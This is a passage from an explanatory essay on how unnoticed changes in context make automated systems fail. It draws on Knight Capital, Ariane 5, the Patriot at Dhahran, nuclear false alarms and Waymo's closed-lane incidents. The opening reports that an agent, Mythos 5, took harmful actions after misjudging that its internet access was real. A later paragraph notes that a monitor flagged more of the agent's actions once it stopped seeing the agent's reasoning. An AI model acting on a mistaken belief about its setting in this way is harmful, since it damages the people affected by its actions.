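These findings count against Denning and Arquilla's claim that a machine has no access to the context in which people use it. Language models pick up a good deal about their context, including things nobody has told them. Mythos 5 could identify most of the evidence that its internet was real when it saw each piece alone, and could often identify that its actions would harm someone. It failed at the later step of combining the evidence and changing its plan accordingly.

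People judged the context no better in these cases. Denning and Arquilla would leave such judgements to people, but people had told the models that there was no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that this was wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. The earliest incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

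## How an unnoticed change turns into a large loss

How much harm an undiscovered error does depends only partly on how long it lasts. A simple product gives a first estimate:

loss = copies × wrong actions per hour × loss per action × hours until someone stops it

Suppose a change in context causes a program to make a $10 error 100 times an hour, and it takes six hours for an alarm to go off and for someone to respond and stop the program. One copy loses $6,000. If a company runs 1,000 identical copies and the same change affects them all, it loses $6 million.

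Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reasons similarly about weapons that choose their own targets. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between starting to malfunction and the point when a person can correct it. That harm depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes. A software flaw in one weapon is probably present in all others of its type, so Scharre argues that a military should add up the damage potential of every weapon of that type in operation.

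### Copies that fail together

Using identical copies of a program can make a very large loss more likely without raising the average loss. Suppose each of 1,000 programs has a 1% chance per year of making the $6,000 error. On average, ten will make it each year, costing $60,000 in total, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, a year with more than 20 failures should come less than once in 500 years. If the programs are identical and always meet the same change at the same time, they all fail together, so about one year in a hundred costs $6 million and the others cost nothing. A company that could easily absorb a $60,000 loss every year might not survive losing $6 million in one year.

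Running many copies can also shorten the detection delay if someone combines their results. If a monitor needs 600 errors to raise an alarm, one copy takes six hours to reach that number, while 1,000 copies take 22 seconds. The loss when the alarm sounds is $6,000 in both cases. But if staff then take half an hour to shut the system down, the loss grows by another $500 with one copy and by another $500,000 with 1,000 copies. For a large and fast system, most of the loss may therefore come after the alarm.

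Copies of a neural network have the same weights. They don't always act alike, because their inputs differ, but the same situation can mislead nearly all of them, as happened when researchers replayed the British incident with Mythos 5.

### What the product leaves out

The size of the loss depends partly on whether the system's actions can be undone. A shop can cancel most of its mistaken flour orders the next day, so its final loss may be far smaller than it first appeared. When an action can't be undone, as with a missile strike, the first mistake may do all the damage, however quickly someone stops the system afterwards.

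One failure can also cause others. Scharre uses the term "tightly coupled", from Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents, for systems in which a failure in one part spreads to the next too quickly for people to step in. If each failure sets off k others on average, and k is below 1, the expected total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

The expected total is two failures when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the expected total is limited only by the number of parts that can fail.

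Finally, a system's actions can change the context it works in. Suppose 20 shops use the same ordering program, which buys an extra week's flour whenever the mill's stock looks low. One shop's extra order lowers the stock, which prompts the next shop's program to order more. Soon the mill runs out, although nobody is eating more bread. The sales records then show a real shortage, so engineers who retrain the program on them will teach it to order even earlier next time.

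### Knight Capital, 2012

Official records describe four failures of this kind step by step. All four involved hand-written software rather than models that learned from data, so they do not show how often learned systems fail. Learned systems do share the danger of a rule that rests on an unchecked assumption, and speed, copying and delay can multiply the loss in the same way. The repairs are less likely to apply to them, because investigators could often find the faulty code, but a neural network has no line of code where its assumption is written.

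Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US market regulator, describes how this program failed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

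Knight's engineers assumed that a certain marker on an order would activate newly installed code. The same marker had once activated an older function, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, engineers moved the counter used to stop the old function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of eight servers. Nothing went wrong until 1 August, when a new trading scheme opened and orders began to arrive with the marker. The eighth server ran the old function, which had no working counter, so it kept sending orders that were already complete.

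In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. That is about 1,500 trades a second, with an average loss of roughly $115 each. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so its earlier orders helped set the prices of its later ones.

Knight had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the program that was sending orders. Before the market opened, Knight's computers also sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A language-model agent could have read all 97, but agents don't always act on the right information when they have it.

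When the market opened, senior staff noticed a huge holding building up in one account, but could not quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse by activating the old function on those servers too. Knight finally stopped the orders, but it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. On average that day, the unwanted holdings grew fast enough to pass that limit in about a second.

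Knight had an earlier warning about outdated data. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Ariane 5, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from the previous model, Ariane 4, in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement.

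One routine in this software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven numbers that might be too large for their spaces. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep them small enough. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number overflowed. The routine was useful only before lift-off. It kept running afterward because Ariane 4 had needed it to in case the countdown paused late, though Ariane 5 did not.

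The rocket measured its speed correctly, and the software detected the overflow. The software was designed to respond to any error by reporting a failure and shutting down. Engineers had chosen this response for random hardware faults, because a healthy backup unit can then take over. But the backup ran the same software on the same flight, and it had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

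Suppose each of two units has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, both units will fail on about one flight in a million, but if a shared software fault causes both failures, they will fail together on one in 1,000. An identical backup therefore gives no protection against a wrong assumption in the shared software, although it does protect against a worn part.

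Nothing on board could have stopped the error in time. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed it. Nobody ran one because the project's partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the unit's specification.

### A Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft or missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Its designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the US Army used it against much faster Iraqi Scud missiles and often ran it in one place for days.

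After each radar contact, the Patriot's computer predicted where the missible would be next and searched only that area. The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second, and the computer lost a little precision each time it converted the count for the calculation. The error grew with the time since the last restart. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the figures.

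| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift in the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the system's search area had shifted so far that it would lose a Scud. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. It failed to track an incoming Scud and never fired, and the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A working battery might also have missed.

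The Patriot had no built-in recorder that could have revealed the drift. American commanders had portable recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli crews did use them, and on 11 February the Army received their finding that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach the danger point of 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials did not work this out because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

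The crews could have prevented the failure by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. But two weeks after the first evidence of the problem, they still didn't know that they needed to restart it. Corrected software was ready on 16 February but reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In 1960, the United States opened a radar station at Thule in Greenland to give at least 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. The Air Force had told the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) points out that nobody had considered false alarms from the moon.

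On 5 October, days after the station began operating, the moon rose into the radar beams, and the echoes set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force account, staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where missiles would land followed it. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper one, which is slow for a missile whose flight would last 33 to 46 minutes. In a popular version of the story, which Wright repeats, the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Ray doesn't mention this figure, and Wright notes that accounts differ on whether the staff were calm or close to panic.

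Engineers changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer. Vehicles near the radar, test equipment and then satellites caused new false alarms, and engineers fixed each cause after it appeared. This was a reasonable way to learn because the alarms did no damage. The radar could only report an attack, and people had time to judge whether a report made sense before acting on it.

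### From error to escalation

The argument about military AI is that faster, more independent systems would remove that time. Scharre warns that a weapon that chooses its own targets could keep attacking the wrong ones until it runs out of ammunition, that others of its type might do the same at the same time, and that this could cause "unintended escalation in a crisis".

An unnoticed change is more likely to cause a large loss in war than in civilian use. Each side has incomplete information about the other, so nobody can fully test beforehand how two opposing automated systems will react to each other. The enemy also looks for flaws. It may find one that would appear by chance once in ten years and exploit it on the first day of a war, and the same trick may work on every copy of the system.

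Escalation is also a form of feedback, since each side treats the other's response as evidence. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) show how this could begin. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live displays. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off. After more false alarms in 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to signs of an American alert and start a chain reaction. A US defence official could not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

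Such a chain reaction grows when each action provokes, on average, more than one in reply. People can interrupt it only if they have time between steps. During the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that reduced the human role. If the system detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the country's leaders, a few officers in a bunker could start a largely automatic retaliation.

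No war is known to have begun this way. When Scharre wrote in 2016, fully autonomous weapons were rare, so he relied on comparisons with power stations, spacecraft and older air defences. These comparisons are good evidence that complex, fast systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, but we can't learn from them how often such a failure would lead to war.

### Whether people do better

One objection is that people make the same mistakes, and Scharre's own examples support it. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile, the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, and a human operator had approved the shot. On 2 April, a false missile track appeared on another battery's screen. The operator switched the battery to "ready", unaware or forgetting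 that in its current mode it would then fire by itself. The battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

The operators therefore did not provide the protection their role suggests. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Suppose a computer misidentifies one aircraft in 10,000, and an operator who makes an independent check approves 5% of those errors. One aircraft in 200,000 is then shot at by mistake. If the operator always agrees with the computer, the rate is one in 10,000, the same as with no operator.

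Comparing only how often people and machines err leaves out how the errors are spread over time. Suppose human crews make ten separate mistaken attacks a year, while an automated system makes none for 50 years and then 100 in an hour. The automated system averages two a year, a fifth of the crews' rate. But governments can usually explain a single mistaken attack and apologise for it, while 100 at once may look like the start of a war. Whether the machine is safer depends on how much worse 100 simultaneous errors are than 100 isolated ones.

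*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, raises a different objection. It argues that the most common fears about military AI involve little real risk of civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process of planning and approval. That process catches many errors. However, Knight's trading program was also one step in a larger process, and although several checks were applied to orders before they reached the program, none covered what it did afterwards.

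### Whether the safeguards would hold again

Safeguards against nuclear false alarms have held so far. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* reports that in October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a missile from a submarine, and officials held an emergency conference. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced zeros with twos in messages about the number of missiles launched, and bomber crews started their engines. Separate warning sensors showed no attack, and the alert ended, as had also happened with an alert in November 1979. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction.

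The safe outcomes of these false alarms are evidence that human judgement and independent sensors work. NORAD officers told a senator that almost from the start they had thought the November 1979 warning was very probably false. But the number of serious cases is small, at seven if we count one alarm in 1960, two in 1979, three in 1980 and one in 1983. If each had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 48% chance that all seven ended safely. The record is also biased towards safe outcomes, because historians could hardly have compiled it if one of the alarms had ended in nuclear war.

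Circumstances may also have helped. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have acted more rashly if a false alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Plans for a faster response would also have left officials less time to question a warning. In 1979 William Odom, a White House official, opposed launching missiles on electronic warning alone because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019).

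Odom also telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, during the November 1979 alarm. According to Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, Odom first reported 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Brzezinski was a minute away from waking the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. If two automated systems exchanged attacks within seconds, there would be no time for such a correction.

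## Limiting the harm from changes that go undetected

When automated systems act within seconds, protection against a changed context has to be in place before the change. Having the system hold back whenever it is unsure handles known unknowns, but it may not help after an unnoticed change, because the system's confidence may be as high as ever.

### When confidence is the wrong guide

The usual rule for abstaining is to act only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Let p be the system's confidence, G the gain if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worthwhile when

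pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(G + L)

Suppose the lender whose customers included hotel and restaurant workers earns £500 on each loan that a customer repays and loses £5,000 on each default. It should lend when its confidence in repayment is above 5,000/5,500, or about 91%. The model's confidence is 98% for the 200 hotel and restaurant workers and 95% for the other 800 applicants, so everyone gets a loan, even after tourism collapses and 20% of the first group default.

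A worried manager might respond by demanding more confidence.

| Minimum confidence | Who gets a loan | Profit before the shock | Profit after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | All 1,000 applicants | £258,000 | £60,000 |
| 97% | Only the 200 hotel and restaurant workers | £78,000 | −£120,000 |
| 99% | Nobody | £0 | £0 |

Raising the minimum to 97% turns a reduced profit into a loss, because the lender now rejects the 800 people who are still a good risk and keeps the 200 who aren't. The best policy after the shock is to lend only to the 800, for a profit of £180,000. No minimum produces that policy, because the model wrongly ranks the 200 above the 800.

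The rule is sound if p is right. When p may be wrong, designers need limits that rely on other information or that contain the damage however confident the system is.

### Operating domains

An operating domain can supply such limits if its conditions are checked independently of the system's confidence. For a self-driving car, satellite positioning can show whether the road is permitted, a weather service can report heavy rain, and a self-test can detect a blocked camera. If any of these checks fails, the car should not start the trip, even if its driving software reports 99.9% confidence about the way ahead.

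Engineers call this the operational design domain, and in some places a regulator must approve it. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* notes that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for the company's cars in November 2025, adding parts of northern and southern California.

Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain in April 2026 because of floods. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that on faster roads a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping. Waymo had no finished repair, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA. These changes kept the cars away from places and weather in which they might have to judge the depth of water, so they did not have to become better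 at it.

This kind of limit works only if someone has identified the dangerous condition, a separate measurement can detect it, and the limit is set in the right place. It also makes the company turn away passengers on many days when the road would have been passable.

### Known and unknown scenarios

A car can also cause harm when every part works as its engineers intended. The international standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise because the specification left something out or because the system does not perform well enough, while another standard covers hazards from broken parts. Ariane 5's software failure would count as a hazard of the kind ISO 21448 describes, although the standard does not apply to rockets.

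ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the engineers | An open lane in dry weather | A lane closed with cones |
| Unknown to the engineers | A harmless novelty, such as an unusual billboard | A danger that nobody has listed |

Ansys, which makes engineering software, says the standard's main aim is to reduce the number of unknown and unsafe scenarios, especially by discovering them. The standard's remedies for known hazards include modifying the system, restricting what it may do and handing control to someone else.

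Engineers can't test a scenario they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often such scenarios cause trouble. If dangerous surprises occur at a rate r per trip, the chance of seeing none in n trips is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn = 3. After 30,000 trips without a surprise, engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. This estimate depends on future trips resembling past ones, as does a test on held-out data.

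"Known" in this scheme means known to the engineers, and a car may still fail to recognise a known scenario when it meets one. For example, every self-driving company knows that road crews close lanes, but a car may not recognise a particular closure.

### Closed lanes on American freeways

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who then restricted freeway driving |
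|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | The DMV in California, then Waymo elsewhere |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's filings with NHTSA, describes the spring events. It attributes the problem to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car could have detected the cones and still made the wrong choice.

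SFist (2026) reprinted a passenger's account from that week, which describes a car that "blasted through cones" and accelerated past construction trucks with police behind it. The passenger could see that the road was closed and "felt utterly helpless".

Waymo's safety committee first met about the Phoenix events on 20 April, nine days after the first event and one day after five more. In May it restricted freeway driving within a day. Waymo then updated the software on 3,871 cars and began returning them to freeways on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for staff to help a car remotely.

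Most of this repair depended on the car detecting construction zones, the ability that had failed, because a car can't slow down for a zone it doesn't detect. Information about planned closures depends less on that ability, since the car doesn't have to interpret cones, but it can't cover a lane that police close after a crash.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 closed-lane incidents, citing Waymo's recall documents. There were 13 events in the spring, but without the number of freeway miles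 driven in each period, these totals can't show whether the repair made such errors rarer.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the Route 101 incident had occurred despite the earlier corrections (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways. Waymo also withdrew its cars from freeways in other states. Freeway trips had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

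In each case, people changed the operating domain after the cars had made mistakes. A ban on freeways is crude, but a car needs only its location to follow it. The ban makes passengers' trips longer, even on the many nights when no lane is closed. At the end of November it was still Waymo's only remedy for the problem, and by then it covered all 4,488 of the company's cars.

### The same cars' safety record

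Waymo's cars have nevertheless crashed much less often than human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes. The rate of crashes that caused a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

The company has an interest in these figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

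This record can't show how safe the cars are on freeways, because Waymo's cars have driven too few miles there to be included in its comparison with human drivers. An average also gives little weight to a rare condition, even one in which many cars make the same mistake on the same night. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures, so the case for the ban depends on what could have happened to a road crew. If passengers who lose their freeway trips ride with human drivers instead, ordinary crashes may offset part of the ban's benefit.

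### Why stopping can be dangerous

Once a car is outside its domain, it needs a fallback. Stopping is usually the natural choice on a quiet street, but on a freeway another vehicle may hit the stopped car from behind.

Suppose a self-driving car is safe driving on if its lane is open but has a one-in-100 chance of a serious crash if the lane is closed for construction. Stopping carries a chance of one in 1,000 in a moving freeway lane and one in 100,000 on a quiet street. The car should then stop if the chance of a closure is above 10% on the freeway or 0.1% on the quiet street. Its own estimate of that chance may be wrong, so designers do better to plan a fallback for each type of road in advance, such as slowing down and leaving at the next exit on a freeway.

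Stopping can also fail because the car starts again too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025, describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A separate recall in November 2026 came after an intersection collision in which a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A fallback therefore needs a rule for when to end it, and losing sight of the warning should not count as a sign that the hazard has passed.

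A second fallback can undo the first, as happened with a driverless car run by the company Cruise in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, but here the safest action was to stay still.

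A fallback that is safe for one car may not be safe for a fleet. The eWeek article *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* recounts that Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a San Francisco blackout that cut power to traffic signals. One car waiting at a dark signal delays a few people, but hundreds waiting at the same time can block ambulances across a city.

Crash statistics only partly measure these harms. Waymo counts a crash in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, but not one in which two other vehicles collide while avoiding it. Crash statistics also leave out ambulance delays.

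### Caps on unreviewed actions

A cap limits how much a system may do before a person reviews the results. It works even if nobody foresees what will go wrong. If a program can spend at most £10,000 between reviews, an unnoticed change can't make it waste more than that before the next review.

Caps are often expensive, though. Suppose the lender allows only 50 loans a year to hotel and restaurant workers instead of 200. If tourism collapses, the lender loses £30,000 on these loans instead of £120,000. In an ordinary year, it earns £19,500 instead of £78,000. The cap saves £90,000 in a year when tourism collapses and costs £58,500 in an ordinary year, so it raises average profit only if tourism collapses in more than about 39% of years. A lender might still want the cap if losing £120,000 would put it out of business.

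A cap well above normal activity barely interferes with it, but catches only systems that start doing far more than usual. Knight Capital's runaway trading program was one, and an automatic control at the account's existing limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss. In the lender's shock, the number of loans doesn't change, so only a cap low enough to interfere with ordinary lending would help.

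A fleet of AI systems needs its own loss limit, because a limit of $2,000 on each of 1,000 copies still allows a single change to cost $2 million. The review must also come late enough to show results. A lender that reviews new loans after a month will learn little if customers take a year to default, so a better cap would apply to all loans whose outcomes are still unknown.

### Actions that people can undo

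A waiting period before an irreversible action can give people time to cancel it. Suppose an agent pays suppliers, and the bank holds each payment before sending it. If staff take three days on average to discover a mistaken payment, and the chance of discovering it stays constant over time, a one-day hold catches 28% of mistakes, a three-day hold 63% and a week's hold 90%. The hold also delays correct payments, so a week's hold makes honest suppliers wait a week for their money.

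The method works only if someone notices the mistake during the hold, so it does not help with a mistake that only the outcome reveals, such as a loan to someone who will default next year. It also relies on cancelling to restore the earlier situation. A shop that cancels a flour order in time loses little, but if it cancels a correct order by mistake, it may have no flour on Monday.

### Gradual release

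Engineers can also limit the number of copies of new software in use by releasing it to a few machines first. Suppose a fleet of 5,000 cars makes 100,000 trips a day, and new software causes a dangerous error once in 10,000 trips. Suppose also that staff need three days after the first error to recognise the problem and withdraw the software.

If the whole fleet gets the update, there will be about ten errors a day, and about 31 before the software is withdrawn. If only 50 cars get it, the first error comes after ten days on average, and there are about 1.3 errors in total. But the trial must run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of at least one error, and during that time the other 4,950 cars do without whatever the update improves.

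The 50 cars must also drive in the conditions that the rest will face. A month's trial in summer includes no ice. Waymo notes that its safety comparison covers cities with little snow, so a good result there is weak evidence about a winter in Chicago. The spring incidents show a similar problem with geography. After the cars missed signs at ramps in Phoenix, Waymo took measures that didn't prevent them from driving between cones in the Bay Area.

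Gradual release tests new software under current conditions. It offers much less protection if conditions change later, because by then every machine is running the software.

Outsiders need good data to decide when a fleet is ready to grow, and IIHS found that the United States doesn't have that data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

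### Checks that do not share assumptions

A second system can catch the first system's errors if it makes different ones. Suppose each of two checks misses 5% of dangerous situations. If their misses are independent, both checks will miss 0.25% of these situations. If two-fifths of each check's misses come from a shared assumption, both will miss about 2.1%, more than eight times as many.

Independence is hard to achieve even when separate people do the work. In 1986, Nancy Leveson and John Knight reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Different programmers make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

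Using a different source of information helps more. A road authority's list of closures can be out of date, but it won't be wrong because of how the cones look to a camera. Separate radars and satellites ended the false missile alerts of 1979 and 1980 for the same reason. Anthropic's monitor became somewhat more independent of Mythos 5 when it no longer received the agent's written reasoning, and it then flagged far more of the agent's actions.

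A second check costs money to build and adds false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly stop the system in 1% of ordinary operations, and either one can stop it, about 2% of those operations will end in an unnecessary fallback.

### People as supervisors

Human supervisors are a popular second check because they have senses and background knowledge that the machine lacks, but watching a reliable machine is dull. Drivers of the partly automated cars on sale to the public, which IIHS distinguishes from Waymo's driverless cars, must stay ready to take over at any moment. The monotony can make them less attentive, and many trust the technology too much.

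In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A system that makes mistakes at a low, steady rate may therefore be the hardest kind to supervise.

Experience gives supervisors little practice at catching failures if failures are rare. Someone who spends 2,000 hours a year supervising a machine that fails once every 10,000 hours will see one failure every five years. Airports partly address this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage, which gives screeners practice and shows managers how many fakes they miss. Checking the fakes takes up working time, and they can include only threats that someone has already thought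 of.

A supervisor who notices the change also needs time to act. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who were asked to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency took between about two and 26 seconds to do so. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in two seconds and 800 metres in 26. Drivers usually respond faster in an emergency, but they may put their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation.

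Waymo avoids the sudden handover by having the car do all the driving. In difficult situations, the car can request information from remote staff. This works well for known unknowns, but a car that drives into a closed lane without detecting the closure won't send a request. Staff therefore need some other signal, such as a match between the car's position and a list of closures.

People who supervise AI agents can likewise approve each action or step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have become complacent about approvals or learned where their attention was useful. The figures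 don't show how many harmful actions either group missed.

Requiring approval for every action is a poor use of a supervisor's attention. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the supervisor will approve harmless requests for about 50 days before a harmful one appears. Asking only about payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo might cut the requests to five a day. But this only works if someone has classified the actions correctly, and an agent can still do damage through a long series of small steps that never require approval.

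### What people notice

People are most likely to notice a change when they can perceive it directly and the machine can't interpret it. The passenger in the Bay Area saw a closed road, and Instacart's shoppers saw empty shelves. Nurses in Michigan complained about the flood of sepsis alerts because they had to answer them. Understanding purpose also helps, as it did when Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet missile warning in 1983.

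People are much worse at noticing a change in context when their only information comes from the machine. The Patriot operator in Iraq saw a missile track on a screen and had no separate view of the American aircraft. A loan officer who sees only the applications given to the lender's model can't tell from them that tourism has collapsed, but might learn it from a newspaper. People also have trouble noticing slow changes, because each month looks much like the last. A monitor with a fixed baseline is better at finding them.

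Noticing a change also does little good unless people have the authority and the means to act, as the staff of Knight Capital found. A company could give every passenger and nurse a button to stop the system, but some would press it when nothing was wrong. On a freeway, an abrupt stop could cause the crash that the passenger feared, so the button would have to start a planned fallback, such as leaving at the next exit.
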